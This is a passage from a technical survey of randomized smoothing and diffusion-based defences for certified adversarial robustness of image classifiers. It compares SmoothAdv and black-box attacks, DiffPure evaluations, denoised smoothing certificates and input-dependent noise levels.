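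Salman and colleagues nevertheless found the attack "quite weak", and suspected that the estimates varied too much between samples. A rough calculation supports this explanation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each vector εᵢ/σ² is about 55/σ long, while the true gradient of a vote share is at most about 0.4/σ long. If f returns the correct class on half the copies, averaging 128 draws leaves a random error of about 3.5/σ, nearly nine times the longest possible gradient. Reducing the error to the length of that gradient would take nearly 10,000 draws per step, or about 470,000 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Backpropagation avoids most of this computation because each pass gives a slope for every pixel value at once.

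If the base classifier hides its gradients, the attacker may have to fall back on Stein's lemma or on an approximation such as BPDA, and a weak attack will again make accuracy look too high. The certificate stays the same, so hidden gradients can widen the gap between attacked and certified accuracy without making g any more robust.

### Training on the attack

Salman and colleagues also used SmoothAdv to train better base classifiers. For each training image, they drew one or more noise vectors and ran a few attack steps against the smoothed classifier. They then added the same noise vectors to the altered image and trained the network to classify the results correctly. They reused the noise to make the attack more stable.

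This training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. The ImageNet training used only one noise draw and one or two attack steps per image, so even a weak version of the attack was useful for training.

Thermometer encoding and k-WTA gave misleading results because their designers trained against weak attacks and then measured robustness with similar ones. CERTIFY counts the network's votes on noisy copies of an input, regardless of how the network was trained, so a weak training attack would have produced smaller but still valid radii.

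Salman and colleagues found that the choice of target also mattered, since SmoothAdv networks had higher certified accuracy overall than networks from ordinary adversarial training of f, with or without added noise. Training against larger changes to the input raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered it at small ones.

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the new models was higher than the attacked accuracy of the models that Cohen and colleagues trained. This is much stronger evidence of an improvement than comparing two attack results would be, because no better attack could reverse the ranking.

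### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues had already tried to find out how far beyond R g stays correct. They certified ImageNet images with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.01, then ran PGD on the correctly classified ones with perturbation limits larger than R. The attack took 20 steps of length 0.1 and averaged gradients over 1,000 noise draws at each step. At 1.5R, it succeeded on some images and failed on others.

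A success at 1.5R means that the image's nearest adversarial example lies between R and 1.5R, so no proof could have extended the radius by more than half. A failure is much less informative, because the attack maximised the average of the losses, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is "not actually the attack objective of interest". They leave effective attacks on smoothing to others. Too few draws was probably not the problem, since the attack used 1,000, almost eight times the number at which SmoothAdv stopped improving on CIFAR-10.

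Even a perfect attack would fail just beyond R on many images, because real networks are rarely as bad as the worst case in the proof.

### Black-box attacks on smoothing

SmoothAdv needs the network's weights. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) studied attackers who see only the class the smoothed classifier returns. It tested three such attacks, HSJA, SurFree and RayS, on 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries per image.

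On average, the attacks needed changes at least 30 times as long as the certified radius. This ratio may overstate how cautious the certificates were, because the attackers had little information and a white-box attack might have found much shorter changes. The noise levels were also low, which limits the radius CERTIFY can return. At σ = 0.05, for example, the largest radius it can return with 100,000 samples is 0.19.

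The settings that gave large certificates were often poor at resisting these attacks. Certification benefits from many noisy copies and a large σ, but the attacks were less effective when the classifier used few copies. Increasing σ reduced accuracy without making the attacks much harder. Maho and colleagues also tested a network trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25. It was no more accurate or robust than an ordinary network smoothed with σ = 0.15, and against RayS it did worse than an ordinary network with no smoothing.

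Voting over only a few copies hinders all three attacks because they use binary search. The attacker starts with one image that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong, then repeatedly tests the midpoint to find the boundary between them. Near the boundary, a small vote is unreliable. If one class's true share is 55%, a majority vote over 101 copies returns the other class about 16% of the time, whereas a vote over 10,001 copies almost never does. One wrong answer sends the search to the wrong place. This affects HSJA most, because it then estimates the boundary's slope from random changes around that point. If the point is too far from the boundary, every answer is the same and the attack sometimes crashes.

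This part of the protection is a form of gradient obfuscation. Using fewer copies makes the answers noisier but doesn't move the boundary of g. An attacker can undo the effect by submitting each image several times and taking the majority answer. The extra queries may be enough to stop an attacker with a strict query limit, but this protection doesn't increase true robust accuracy.

Smoothing can also move the boundary. Where the region of a wrong class bulges towards an image, many noisy copies miss the bulge, so the boundary of g is further from the image than the boundary of f. Where the region curves the other way, smoothing brings the boundary closer. Maho and colleagues use this geometry to explain how smoothing can make adversarial changes longer.

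Random answers also make it less clear what counts as an adversarial example. Maho and colleagues propose setting a required success rate, so that an image is adversarial at level 0.8 if the sampled classifier gets it wrong at least 80% of the time. Reaching that level took only slightly larger changes than reaching 50%. With 100 copies, the correct class's share has to fall only to about 46%, and the attacker can achieve this by moving as little as a tenth of σ past the boundary of g.

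### Forced abstention

An attacker can make PREDICT abstain inside the certified radius by lowering the correct class's share to just above one half. The fraction of the radius exposed to this attack depends on the number of noisy copies.

With σ = 0.5 and a correct-class share of 99%, the radius is 1.163. Against the worst-case base classifier, PREDICT with 100 copies and α = 0.001 abstains about half the time when the image has moved 0.95, and more often beyond that. An attacker can therefore force frequent abstentions in the outer 18% of the radius. With 10,000 copies, the abstention rate reaches one half at about 1.14, so the attacker can do this in less than 2% of the radius.

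More copies therefore protect against forced abstention, although they made the black-box attacks of Maho and colleagues easier.

The smaller radius that Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying also follows from the theorem's argument. If the correct class has to keep a share of at least q, the radius is

R_q = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With q = 0.75, the radius in the example falls from 1.163 to 0.83. Anywhere inside the smaller radius, PREDICT with 100 copies abstains at most about 3% of the time.

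Abstentions also complicate the comparison between attacked and certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues count an abstention as an error and found that accuracy under attack rose when PREDICT used more copies. If PREDICT uses few copies, attacked accuracy could fall below certified accuracy even though every certificate is valid, because an abstention inside the certified radius does not contradict the theorem. If PREDICT returned a wrong class there instead of abstaining, that would need an explanation.

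### Using attacks to check certificates

Some recent papers attack their own certified models and compare the results with the certificates. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a safety filter that judges an image and a text prompt together. The certificate covers attacks that change the image within an ℓ2 limit and add a limited number of tokens (words or word fragments) to the prompt. The filter returns "unsafe" if the base model would flag more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies, so an attacker has to make nearly every copy look safe.

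Their attack follows SmoothAdv in targeting the smoothed probability, and alternates between changing the text and changing the image. On 20 examples, the probability of "safe" averaged 74.3% at the certified limits. It would have had to exceed 99.995% to break a certificate, and they report no violations. (The paper also describes the 74.3% as the share of trials that crossed the threshold. That would mean most certificates had failed, so it is evidently a mistake.)

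This test was not very demanding. Tripling the image limit raised the average only to 76.6%, which suggests that the image part of the attack was weak. Allowing four more tokens raised it to 90.2%. A single example could also have crossed the threshold without this showing in the average, and the attack's 1,000 samples were too few to measure a probability of one in 22,000.

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, ran a less strict test, using attacks built on a different kind of model and transferred to the smoothed models. The smoothed models were language models that read descriptions of network traffic, with noise added only to features that an attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes. Between 91.4% and 100% of the attacks failed, while certified accuracy in the same settings was between 59.4% and 81.7%.

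The order is what we would expect, but the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing. The attacks were limited in ℓ∞ distance and the certificates cover ℓ2 distance, so some attacks may have gone outside the certified radius. The attack figures also leave out inputs the model misclassified before any attack, whereas certified accuracy counts them as failures. Li therefore calls the comparison a consistency check, not a proof of soundness.

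Even a strong attack inside the radius R would test only the program, because the theorem is already proved for every base classifier. If an attack changes the class inside R, the first step is to repeat the vote with many fresh noisy copies, because the change may be a sampling error. The certificate may also be one of the few false ones that α allows. If violations are more common than α allows, the program is probably breaking one of the theorem's conditions.

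One possible cause is a mistake with units. Many networks first standardise an image by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before this step so that σ and R are in ordinary pixel units. If a program added the noise afterwards but still reported R in pixel units, every reported radius would be about five times too large. The theorem would still hold, but a good attack could quickly find adversarial examples inside the reported radii.

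Developers can make the check more sensitive by looking at vote shares as well as classes. The proof limits how far the correct class's share can fall when the image moves a given distance. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, moving the image by 0.5 must leave a share of at least 91%. If a large fresh sample gives 80%, there is a bug even if the class hasn't changed. A linear base classifier provides another test, because R is then the exact distance to the boundary. An attack straight towards the boundary should fail just inside R and succeed just outside it.

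## Diffusion purification and denoised smoothing compared

Diffusion purification and diffusion denoised smoothing both add Gaussian noise to an image, remove it with a diffusion model and classify the result. Purification does this once, and the evidence for its robustness is that attacks have failed. Denoised smoothing does it thousands of times and counts the predictions for each class, so the smoothing theorem applies.

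A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise of many strengths from images. Image generators start from pure noise and apply such a model repeatedly to produce a picture. Both defences instead start from a real image with a moderate amount of noise.

### DiffPure step by step

The best-known purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reasoned that an adversarial change is small and local, so noise should drown it out while the object stays recognisable. DiffPure works as follows:

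1. Fix a noise time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise). For CIFAR-10, t* is 0.1.
2. Shrink the image slightly and add noise: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
3. Go back from t* to 0 in small steps, 100 of them on CIFAR-10. At each step, the diffusion model estimates which direction leads to more probable images. The program moves the image a little that way and adds a little fresh noise.
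4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

With a common noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1, so the noise is equivalent to smoothing with σ of about 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Diffusion purification needs enough noise to remove the adversarial change without erasing the object. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images never move further apart as noise is added. But the theorem doesn't establish that they are close enough at the chosen diffusion time t* for the classifier to be right, so it doesn't certify the prediction for any particular image.

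### Why the gradients are hard to compute

An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to backpropagate through all 100 steps, each of which runs a deep network. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, count thousands of layers in the whole chain, enough for gradients to vanish or explode as they did in Defense-GAN. Ordinary backpropagation also stores every intermediate result, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. The noise is redrawn on each run, so the gradient from one run applies only to that draw of the noise.

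BPDA avoids the chain by treating purification as the identity on the backward pass. This works poorly for diffusion purifiers because the identity approximates them badly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on unaltered images and finds that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes, whereas blurring and JPEG compression return something close to the input.

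Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation to carry the gradient back from the purified image to the noisy one. The method stores no intermediate results, so memory use stays constant. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations in finite steps, and the numerical errors can make it inaccurate.

Checkpointing is a more reliable alternative. The program saves only the image after each step. During the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time to recover the values it needs, then discards them. This requires about one extra forward pass and gives the exact gradient if the rerun matches the original.

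### DiffPure under better attacks

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. The shorter chain fits in memory, so they could backpropagate through it directly. They used the surrogate only to compute gradients and tested the resulting images on the full defence. Under PGD with EOT, accuracy was 74.38% using adjoint gradients and 46.84% using the surrogate. Under AutoAttack with the surrogate, it was 63.60%, so the choice of attack also mattered.

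Kang and colleagues kept the adjoint method for DiffPure but added a second objective. Besides fooling the classifier, their attack pushes the partly denoised images away from the partly noised ones at the same noise level, which supplies a gradient in the middle of the diffusion chain. The attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured 45.83% robust accuracy in *ADBM*, using 200 steps of PGD with checkpointing and 20 noise draws per step. Doubling the steps or the draws made no real difference. They compare this with earlier results of 71.29% and 51.13%, but those evidently belong to the larger WideResNet-70-16, so their figure isn't a one-point improvement on Lee and Kim's.

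By then the results seemed to have settled in the mid-forties. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that published attack code still computed wrong gradients. One error arose because the diffusion code stored time as a PyTorch tensor, while the checkpointing code stored it as an ordinary floating-point number. The tiny rounding differences added up over the steps. On a test image with DiffPure's usual settings, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient.

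Other errors affected tests of guided purifiers, which use the original image to guide noise removal. Attack code had ignored the gradient through this guidance. The reported accuracy of MimicDiffusion, a guided purifier, was 92.67% under attack. When the attack included the missing gradients, a majority vote over 128 purifications classified only 25.78% of images correctly.

The table gives results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

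| Evaluation | Gradients | WideResNet | An image counts as correct if | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 28-10 | One run is right | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 28-10 | One run is right | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | Adjoint | 28-10 | One run is right | 46.88% |
| Li and colleagues | Checkpointing | 70-16 (inferred) | One run is right | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing | 28-10 | One run is right | 48.05% |
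| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing | 70-16 | Most of ten runs are right | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing | 70-16 | All ten runs are right, at every attack step | 17.19% |

The results between 45% and 49% are too close to tell apart. Lee and Kim tested 512 images, as did Li and colleagues, and Kassis and colleagues tested 256, so the standard errors are two to three percentage points. The corrected gradients therefore did not clearly improve on the best earlier one-run result, although Kassis and colleagues needed only ten attack steps to match it. The attack with corrected gradients did clearly better than another checkpointing attack, which had left robust accuracy at 62.11% in the same kind of test.

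The 17.19% comes from a test that purifies the image ten times at each of up to 100 attack steps and stops at the first mistake, so an image can count as broken by chance alone. This measure is fair only if an attacker can resubmit an image many times, for example to a spam filter.

A majority vote largely removes this problem. It also helps the defence. With 128 runs instead of ten, accuracy under attack rose from 39.45% to 47.72%, even though the attack also used 128 draws and had better gradients.

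Kassis and colleagues then dropped the ℓ∞ limit. Their low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together and uses a learned measure of visual similarity to keep the result looking like the original. DiffPure's noise hides isolated pixel changes better than these smooth ones. Even with a vote over 128 runs, only 2.73% of images were still classified correctly on WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% on WideResNet-70-16. Because the threat model is different, these figures can't be compared with the rest of the table.

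### What robustness remains

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals, contrary to the original explanation that it brings them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purification rarely reverses the change made by the attack, and more often smooths it into a consistent direction.

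Most of the movement during purification comes from the purifier's own noise. When Liu and Wei purified the same image with different noise draws, the outputs moved in largely unrelated directions, with an average correlation of 0.22. When they fixed the noise and varied the input slightly, the correlation was 0.93. With fixed noise, purification reduced the inputs' distance from their centre from about 1.00 to about 0.24. This reduction leaves the classifier with a smaller adversarial change to resist.

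Liu and Wei divide DiffPure's robustness into two parts. The robustness from compression is genuine, because it remains when the attacker knows the noise. The rest comes from randomness, which points the attacker's gradient in a poor direction, and they find that expectation over transformation (EOT) doesn't fully correct this. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) goes further and attributes the robustness mainly to randomness. Liu and Wei cite a result of 16.8% from a test in which the attacker controls for the noise.

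But an attacker on a deployed system doesn't know the next noise draw, so 16.8% is not a better estimate of the quantities in the table. It shows how little the purifier does when the attacker knows the noise.

Researchers disagree about whether an attack should average gradients over the noise. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that only some noise draws are vulnerable, so averaging the gradients from all of them misleads the attack. Their method concentrates on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented it with corrected gradients and found almost no advantage over a standard attack against DiffPure under a majority vote, with a difference of three images out of 256. Against GDMP, a guided purifier, it did worse than the standard attack.

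Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attack with accurate gradients changes the distribution of the purifier's outputs, so the attack works on the diffusion model as well as the classifier. The proof relies on swapping the order of the gradient and the average, the same step that justifies EOT. It explains why purification offers no protection in principle, but not how many images an attack will break within a given limit. Based on the evidence, the true robust accuracy of DiffPure with 128 votes at 8/255 is between zero and about 48%.

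### Newer purifiers

Several later designs try to improve the purifier. Li and colleagues retrain the diffusion model to map noisy adversarial images to clean ones and report an average gain of 4.4 percentage points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also adds adversarial changes to the diffusion model's training.

*TARO* (2026) uses a diffusion model to optimise the image before classification. In its evaluation on CIFAR-10, the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* reduced the accuracy of both one-step denoising and a DiffPure variant to 0.0%, while TARO stayed substantially more robust. TARO was also robust in a second test, which used adversarial images built against the DiffPure variant.

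These results against a recent attack are encouraging, but that attack was designed for other purifiers. The second test is even weaker evidence, since images built to fool one defence often fail against another. DiffPure's first evaluation was also unusually thorough for its time, yet its reported accuracy fell by 24 points within a year. TARO's measured robustness is likewise an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

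### Diffusion denoised smoothing

Denoised smoothing avoids this dependence on attacks. Salman and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as a way to certify an existing classifier without retraining it. The base classifier becomes a denoiser followed by the ordinary classifier:

f(x + ε) = classifier(denoise(x + ε)).

The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about how f works, so it still holds when f is a denoiser followed by a classifier. The denoiser needs no guarantee of its own. If it removes noise poorly, the votes split and the certified radius shrinks.

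Weak denoisers limited the early results of denoised smoothing. Salman and colleagues trained their own denoisers and certified 33% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. According to *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), Lee was the first to explore diffusion models for smoothing, in 2021, and that attempt reached 41%. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reached 71.1% by combining a stronger public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either.

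Their method for one noisy copy has four steps:

1. Choose σ and find the diffusion time at which (1 − α)/α = σ².
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √α. This gives the diffusion model an image with the kind of noise it was trained on.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its best guess at the clean image.
4. Classify that guess and record one vote.

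Diffusion models usually take pixel values between −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which doubles every distance. A σ of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale therefore becomes 0.5 in the formula, and α is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8.

The rest is ordinary smoothing with PREDICT and CERTIFY. Carlini and colleagues drew 100,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet.

The single denoising step is deliberate. Repeated steps produce sharper images, but each one adds fresh noise and loses some information about the original. Carlini and colleagues show examples in which the full process adds convincing details that belong to another class. The single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, and the classifiers they tried were more accurate on it.

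To find out why a diffusion model used this way beats a denoiser built for the job, Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 denoisers on different ranges of noise. Training on other noise levels evidently helps. At σ = 0.5, a model trained only on that noise level gave 60.1% accuracy on unattacked images, while one trained on the full range gave 72.3%.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, where the classifier was 88.6% accurate on its own.

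| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At radius 3.0 the method was about ten points behind the best specially trained models. Carlini and colleagues suspect that this is because the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is heavy. The small number of samples probably contributed too. With σ = 1 and a failure probability of α = 0.001, certifying radius 3.0 allows at most three wrong votes in 10,000 samples, but about 100 in 100,000.

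On CIFAR-10, a classifier pre-trained on more data had certified accuracies of 76.7% at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5 and 32.1% at 1.0. Fine-tuning it on denoised images raised these to 79.3%, 65.5% and 35.5%. Diffusion denoisers have remained a standard component, and Sun and colleagues used them for their base classifiers in 2025.

### DensePure

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, brought back the random, many-step denoising that Carlini and colleagues had dropped. An ideal reverse process returns a clean image x from a noisy input x_a with probability density proportional to

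p(x) · exp( −‖x − x_a‖² / (2σ²) ),

where p(x) is the density of natural images. It therefore favours images that are both plausible and close to the input. One run may still land on an image of the wrong class, so DensePure runs the process 40 times on each noisy copy, with ten steps per run, classifies all 40 results and takes the majority.

Voting therefore happens at two levels, inside f and in CERTIFY. The 40 runs inside f share the same noisy copy, so they aren't independent draws of the smoothing noise, and their majority counts as a single vote in CERTIFY. Counting them as 40 votes would make the confidence bound invalid. The runs' extra randomness doesn't affect the certificate's validity, because the theorem allows a random base classifier.

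Using more denoising steps improved certified accuracy only when the inner vote was included. Without the vote, more steps lowered certified accuracy, which agrees with what Carlini and colleagues found.

| ImageNet radius | One-step denoising, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | DensePure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| 1.5 | 47.0% | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| 3.0 | 19.0% | 25.8% |

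The rerun scored higher than the original study at every radius, so it is the fairer comparison. DensePure gains about seven points on average, and its results are roughly level with the best ImageNet figures from 2025. Like all smoothing certificates, these certificates cover only changes smaller than the certified radius, so they don't rule out attacks such as GhostCert that use larger changes.

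### Turning purification into a certified defence

DiffPure is closer to a certified defence than its history suggests. Apart from the scaling by √α, its noise step is the one that smoothing uses, and everything after that step can be treated as f. A single run of DiffPure is therefore one vote of a smoothed classifier. To get a certificate, a designer has to do the following:

- Keep the noise level fixed. Plain DiffPure already does, but some newer purifiers don't. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) chooses a different level for each image.
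- Let f see only the noisy copy. Guided purifiers such as GDMP and MimicDiffusion also use the original image, so the attacker has a route around the noise and the proof no longer applies.
- Repeat the whole process with independent noise and return the winner of the vote, or abstain if the vote is too close.
- Compute the radius from a lower confidence bound on the winner's share.

The majority vote that Kassis and colleagues recommend for DiffPure uses the repetition from denoised smoothing but not the abstention or the bound, and they don't offer a formal guarantee for it. One-step denoising reduces the computation per vote enough to make large numbers of votes practical, but a certificate doesn't require it.

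The vote doesn't reduce accuracy on unattacked images. In tests by Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 89.06% with one run to 92.19% with a vote over 128 runs. One-step denoising doesn't seem to reduce it either. When Li and colleagues replaced DiffPure's 100 random steps with a single deterministic step, accuracy rose from 90.49% to 91.80%.

The loss in accuracy on unattacked images comes mainly from the extra noise needed to certify a useful radius. At DiffPure's σ of about 0.17, even a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 0.65. With WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure classifies about 90% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of network with σ = 0.25 and got 83.8%, or 85.9% after fine-tuning. DensePure reached 90% at σ = 0.25, but with far more computation.

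The compute required depends on whether the method returns only a prediction or also a certified radius. A prediction from 100 one-step votes takes 100 passes through the denoiser, the same number as one DiffPure run on CIFAR-10. A certificate from 100,000 votes takes 1,000 times as many, or about two minutes per image at the 825 images per second that Carlini and colleagues measured on one GPU. DensePure takes 400 denoiser passes per vote, or 40 million for a certificate from the same number of votes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lot of compute and suggest a lighter version with 20 passes per vote.

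The certificate also covers a different threat model from most of the DiffPure results. The attacked images that Liu and Wei measured had moved about 1.08 in ℓ2 distance, well beyond the 0.65 that DiffPure's noise level could certify. Lee and Kim tested DiffPure at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, where it kept 79.45% accuracy with WideResNet-28-10. At the same limit, Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% accuracy with that architecture, and 63.8% after fine-tuning. DiffPure's figure is higher, but we can't tell from these results which defence is more robust, because DiffPure's figure is an upper bound on its robustness and the certified figures are lower bounds on the other defence's.

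## Why the noise must not depend on the input

The smoothing theorem compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ and assumes that the noise level σ is the same for both. Many designers would rather choose σ separately for each image, because no single value suits every image. But an attacker who changes the image may then also change σ, which would violate the theorem's assumption.

### The case for choosing σ per image

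The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is proportional to σ, so a small σ gives an easy image, far from any other class, a smaller radius than it could have. But a large σ can hide the details that identify an image close to another class. Some classes lose more accuracy than others. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) cite tests on CIFAR-10 in which raising σ from 0.12 to 1.0 cut accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68%.

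Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, searched for the best σ for each image. They started from the σ used in training, estimated the certified radius, and adjusted σ by gradient ascent to increase the radius. The search gave 0.368 for one image instead of the usual 0.5, and 0.423 for another instead of the usual 0.25. They then ran CERTIFY with the chosen σ. For the ImageNet networks of Cohen and colleagues, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49.0% to 53.6% without retraining. Using per-image noise in training as well raised it to 58.4%.

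### How the proof fails

Suppose CERTIFY uses noise level σ₀ for x, but the deployed classifier uses σ₁ for x + δ. The certificate then applies to a vote at x + δ with noise σ₀, while the classifier's actual vote uses σ₁.

The failure shows up in the density ratio at the centre of the proof. For an image with N values, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original is now

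(σ₀/σ₁)^N · exp( ‖z − x‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x − δ‖²/(2σ₁²) ).

If σ₀ and σ₁ are equal, the squared terms in z cancel and only the direction of δ matters, so the worst-case region is a half-space. If they differ, the squared terms remain, and Súkeník and colleagues show that the worst-case region for the wrong class is a ball or everything outside a ball. The base classifier can then distinguish the two clouds by size as well as position.

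In high dimensions, a small difference in size is easy to detect. Take σ₀ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 0.525, an increase of 5%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how distinguishable two distributions are, as the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities. For a single coordinate with the same centre, it is

ln 1.05 + 1/(2 × 1.05²) − 1/2 ≈ 0.0023 nats,

where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. This is tiny, but the coordinates are independent, so their divergences add up to about 7 nats over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. By comparison, moving the image by 1.0 while σ stays at 0.5 gives a divergence of only 2 nats, however many pixels the image has.

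At σ = 0.5, the length of the noise vector averages 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. At σ = 0.525, it averages 29.1. Suppose f returns A for any input within 28.4 of x and B for everything else. At σ = 0.5, f returns A on 97% of the noisy copies of x, which certifies a radius of nearly 1. If a minute change to the image raises σ to 0.525, f returns B on 97% of the copies, so the smoothed classifier's answer changes from A to B.

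A certificate has to hold for every f, even one as contrived as this. Súkeník and colleagues also give a counterexample to the method of Alfarra and colleagues in only two dimensions. The base classifier returns one class inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and another class everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), the certified radius keeps growing with σ. With σ = 20, the formula gives a radius of about 77, so the certificate covers the origin. But if the search at the origin starts from σ = 0.25, it moves to an even smaller σ, and the smoothed classifier returns the class inside the circle. The origin is therefore an adversarial example within the certified radius.

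### How slowly σ has to vary

Súkeník and colleagues conclude that several earlier input-dependent certificates had no formal basis. They also calculate how far σ can change before certification becomes impossible. The table gives the smallest permitted σ₁/σ₀ for different lower bounds on the top class's vote share.

| Vote share at x | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
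| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

On CIFAR-10 with a vote share of 0.999, a 5% drop in σ rules out any certificate. On ImageNet, a 1% drop does so even if all 100,000 votes agree. These limits apply to tiny changes in the image, so certifying a useful radius requires σ to vary even less. The permitted difference in σ between two typical test images shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the image size N grows.

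It is still possible to build a valid scheme within these limits. Súkeník and colleagues set σ according to an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, and limit how fast it can change:

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r · ‖x − x′‖.

With r = 0.01, σ changes by at most about 1% per unit of distance. To certify a radius, the program checks the largest and smallest σ that an attacker could cause at each distance. The proof allows for σ changing when an attacker alters the image, so it applies to the classifier that is deployed.

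The gains were small. On CIFAR-10, the method certified more images than a fixed σ at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by easing the limit on the radius, but was generally worse at 0.50. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change significantly, and numerical problems prevented the method's use on ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also concludes that the method did not notably improve certified accuracy.

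### Remembering earlier inputs

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their per-image certificates are not sound by themselves, and add a memory to repair them. The program stores every input it has classified, together with the predicted class and the certified ball. If a new input gets a different class from a stored one and their balls overlap, the program applies one of two rules:

- If the new input lies inside the stored ball, it takes the stored class, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
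- If it lies outside, it keeps its class, and its ball shrinks until the two no longer overlap.

An altered copy of a stored image therefore gets the stored image's class. But the answers now depend on the order of the queries. Suppose images u and v are 0.7 apart. Taken alone, u gets class A with radius 0.8 and v gets class B with radius 0.6. The program returns B for v if v arrives first, but A if u arrives first, because v then falls inside u's ball. An attacker can make the program return A for v by submitting u beforehand.

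The certificate applies to the deployed classifier only while the classifier keeps its memory. Súkeník and colleagues point out that restarting the program removes the protection, and that two phones running the same model without sharing their memories can give different answers inside a ball that one of them has certified. The memory also grows with every query.

A deeper objection is that the radius formula becomes unnecessary, because the memory would enforce almost any radius as long as the stored balls didn't collide. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that a program could give every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5 without a collision. Such a result would be meaningless, even though it would beat every published one.

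Alfarra and colleagues never saw a collision between balls with different classes in their experiments, so they treat the versions with and without memory as interchangeable. This is weak evidence for the version without memory, because test images are usually far apart and an attacker would submit an image close to one of them.

### Certifying the choice of σ

A classifier can avoid the need for memory by proving that σ stays the same throughout the certified ball. Sun and colleagues do this with two smoothed classifiers. The first, the variance estimator, looks at the image and chooses a noise level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It always uses the same noise itself, so the ordinary theorem gives a radius R_σ within which its choice can't change. The second classifies the image using the chosen σ and has a radius R_c. The final radius is

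R = min(R_σ, R_c).

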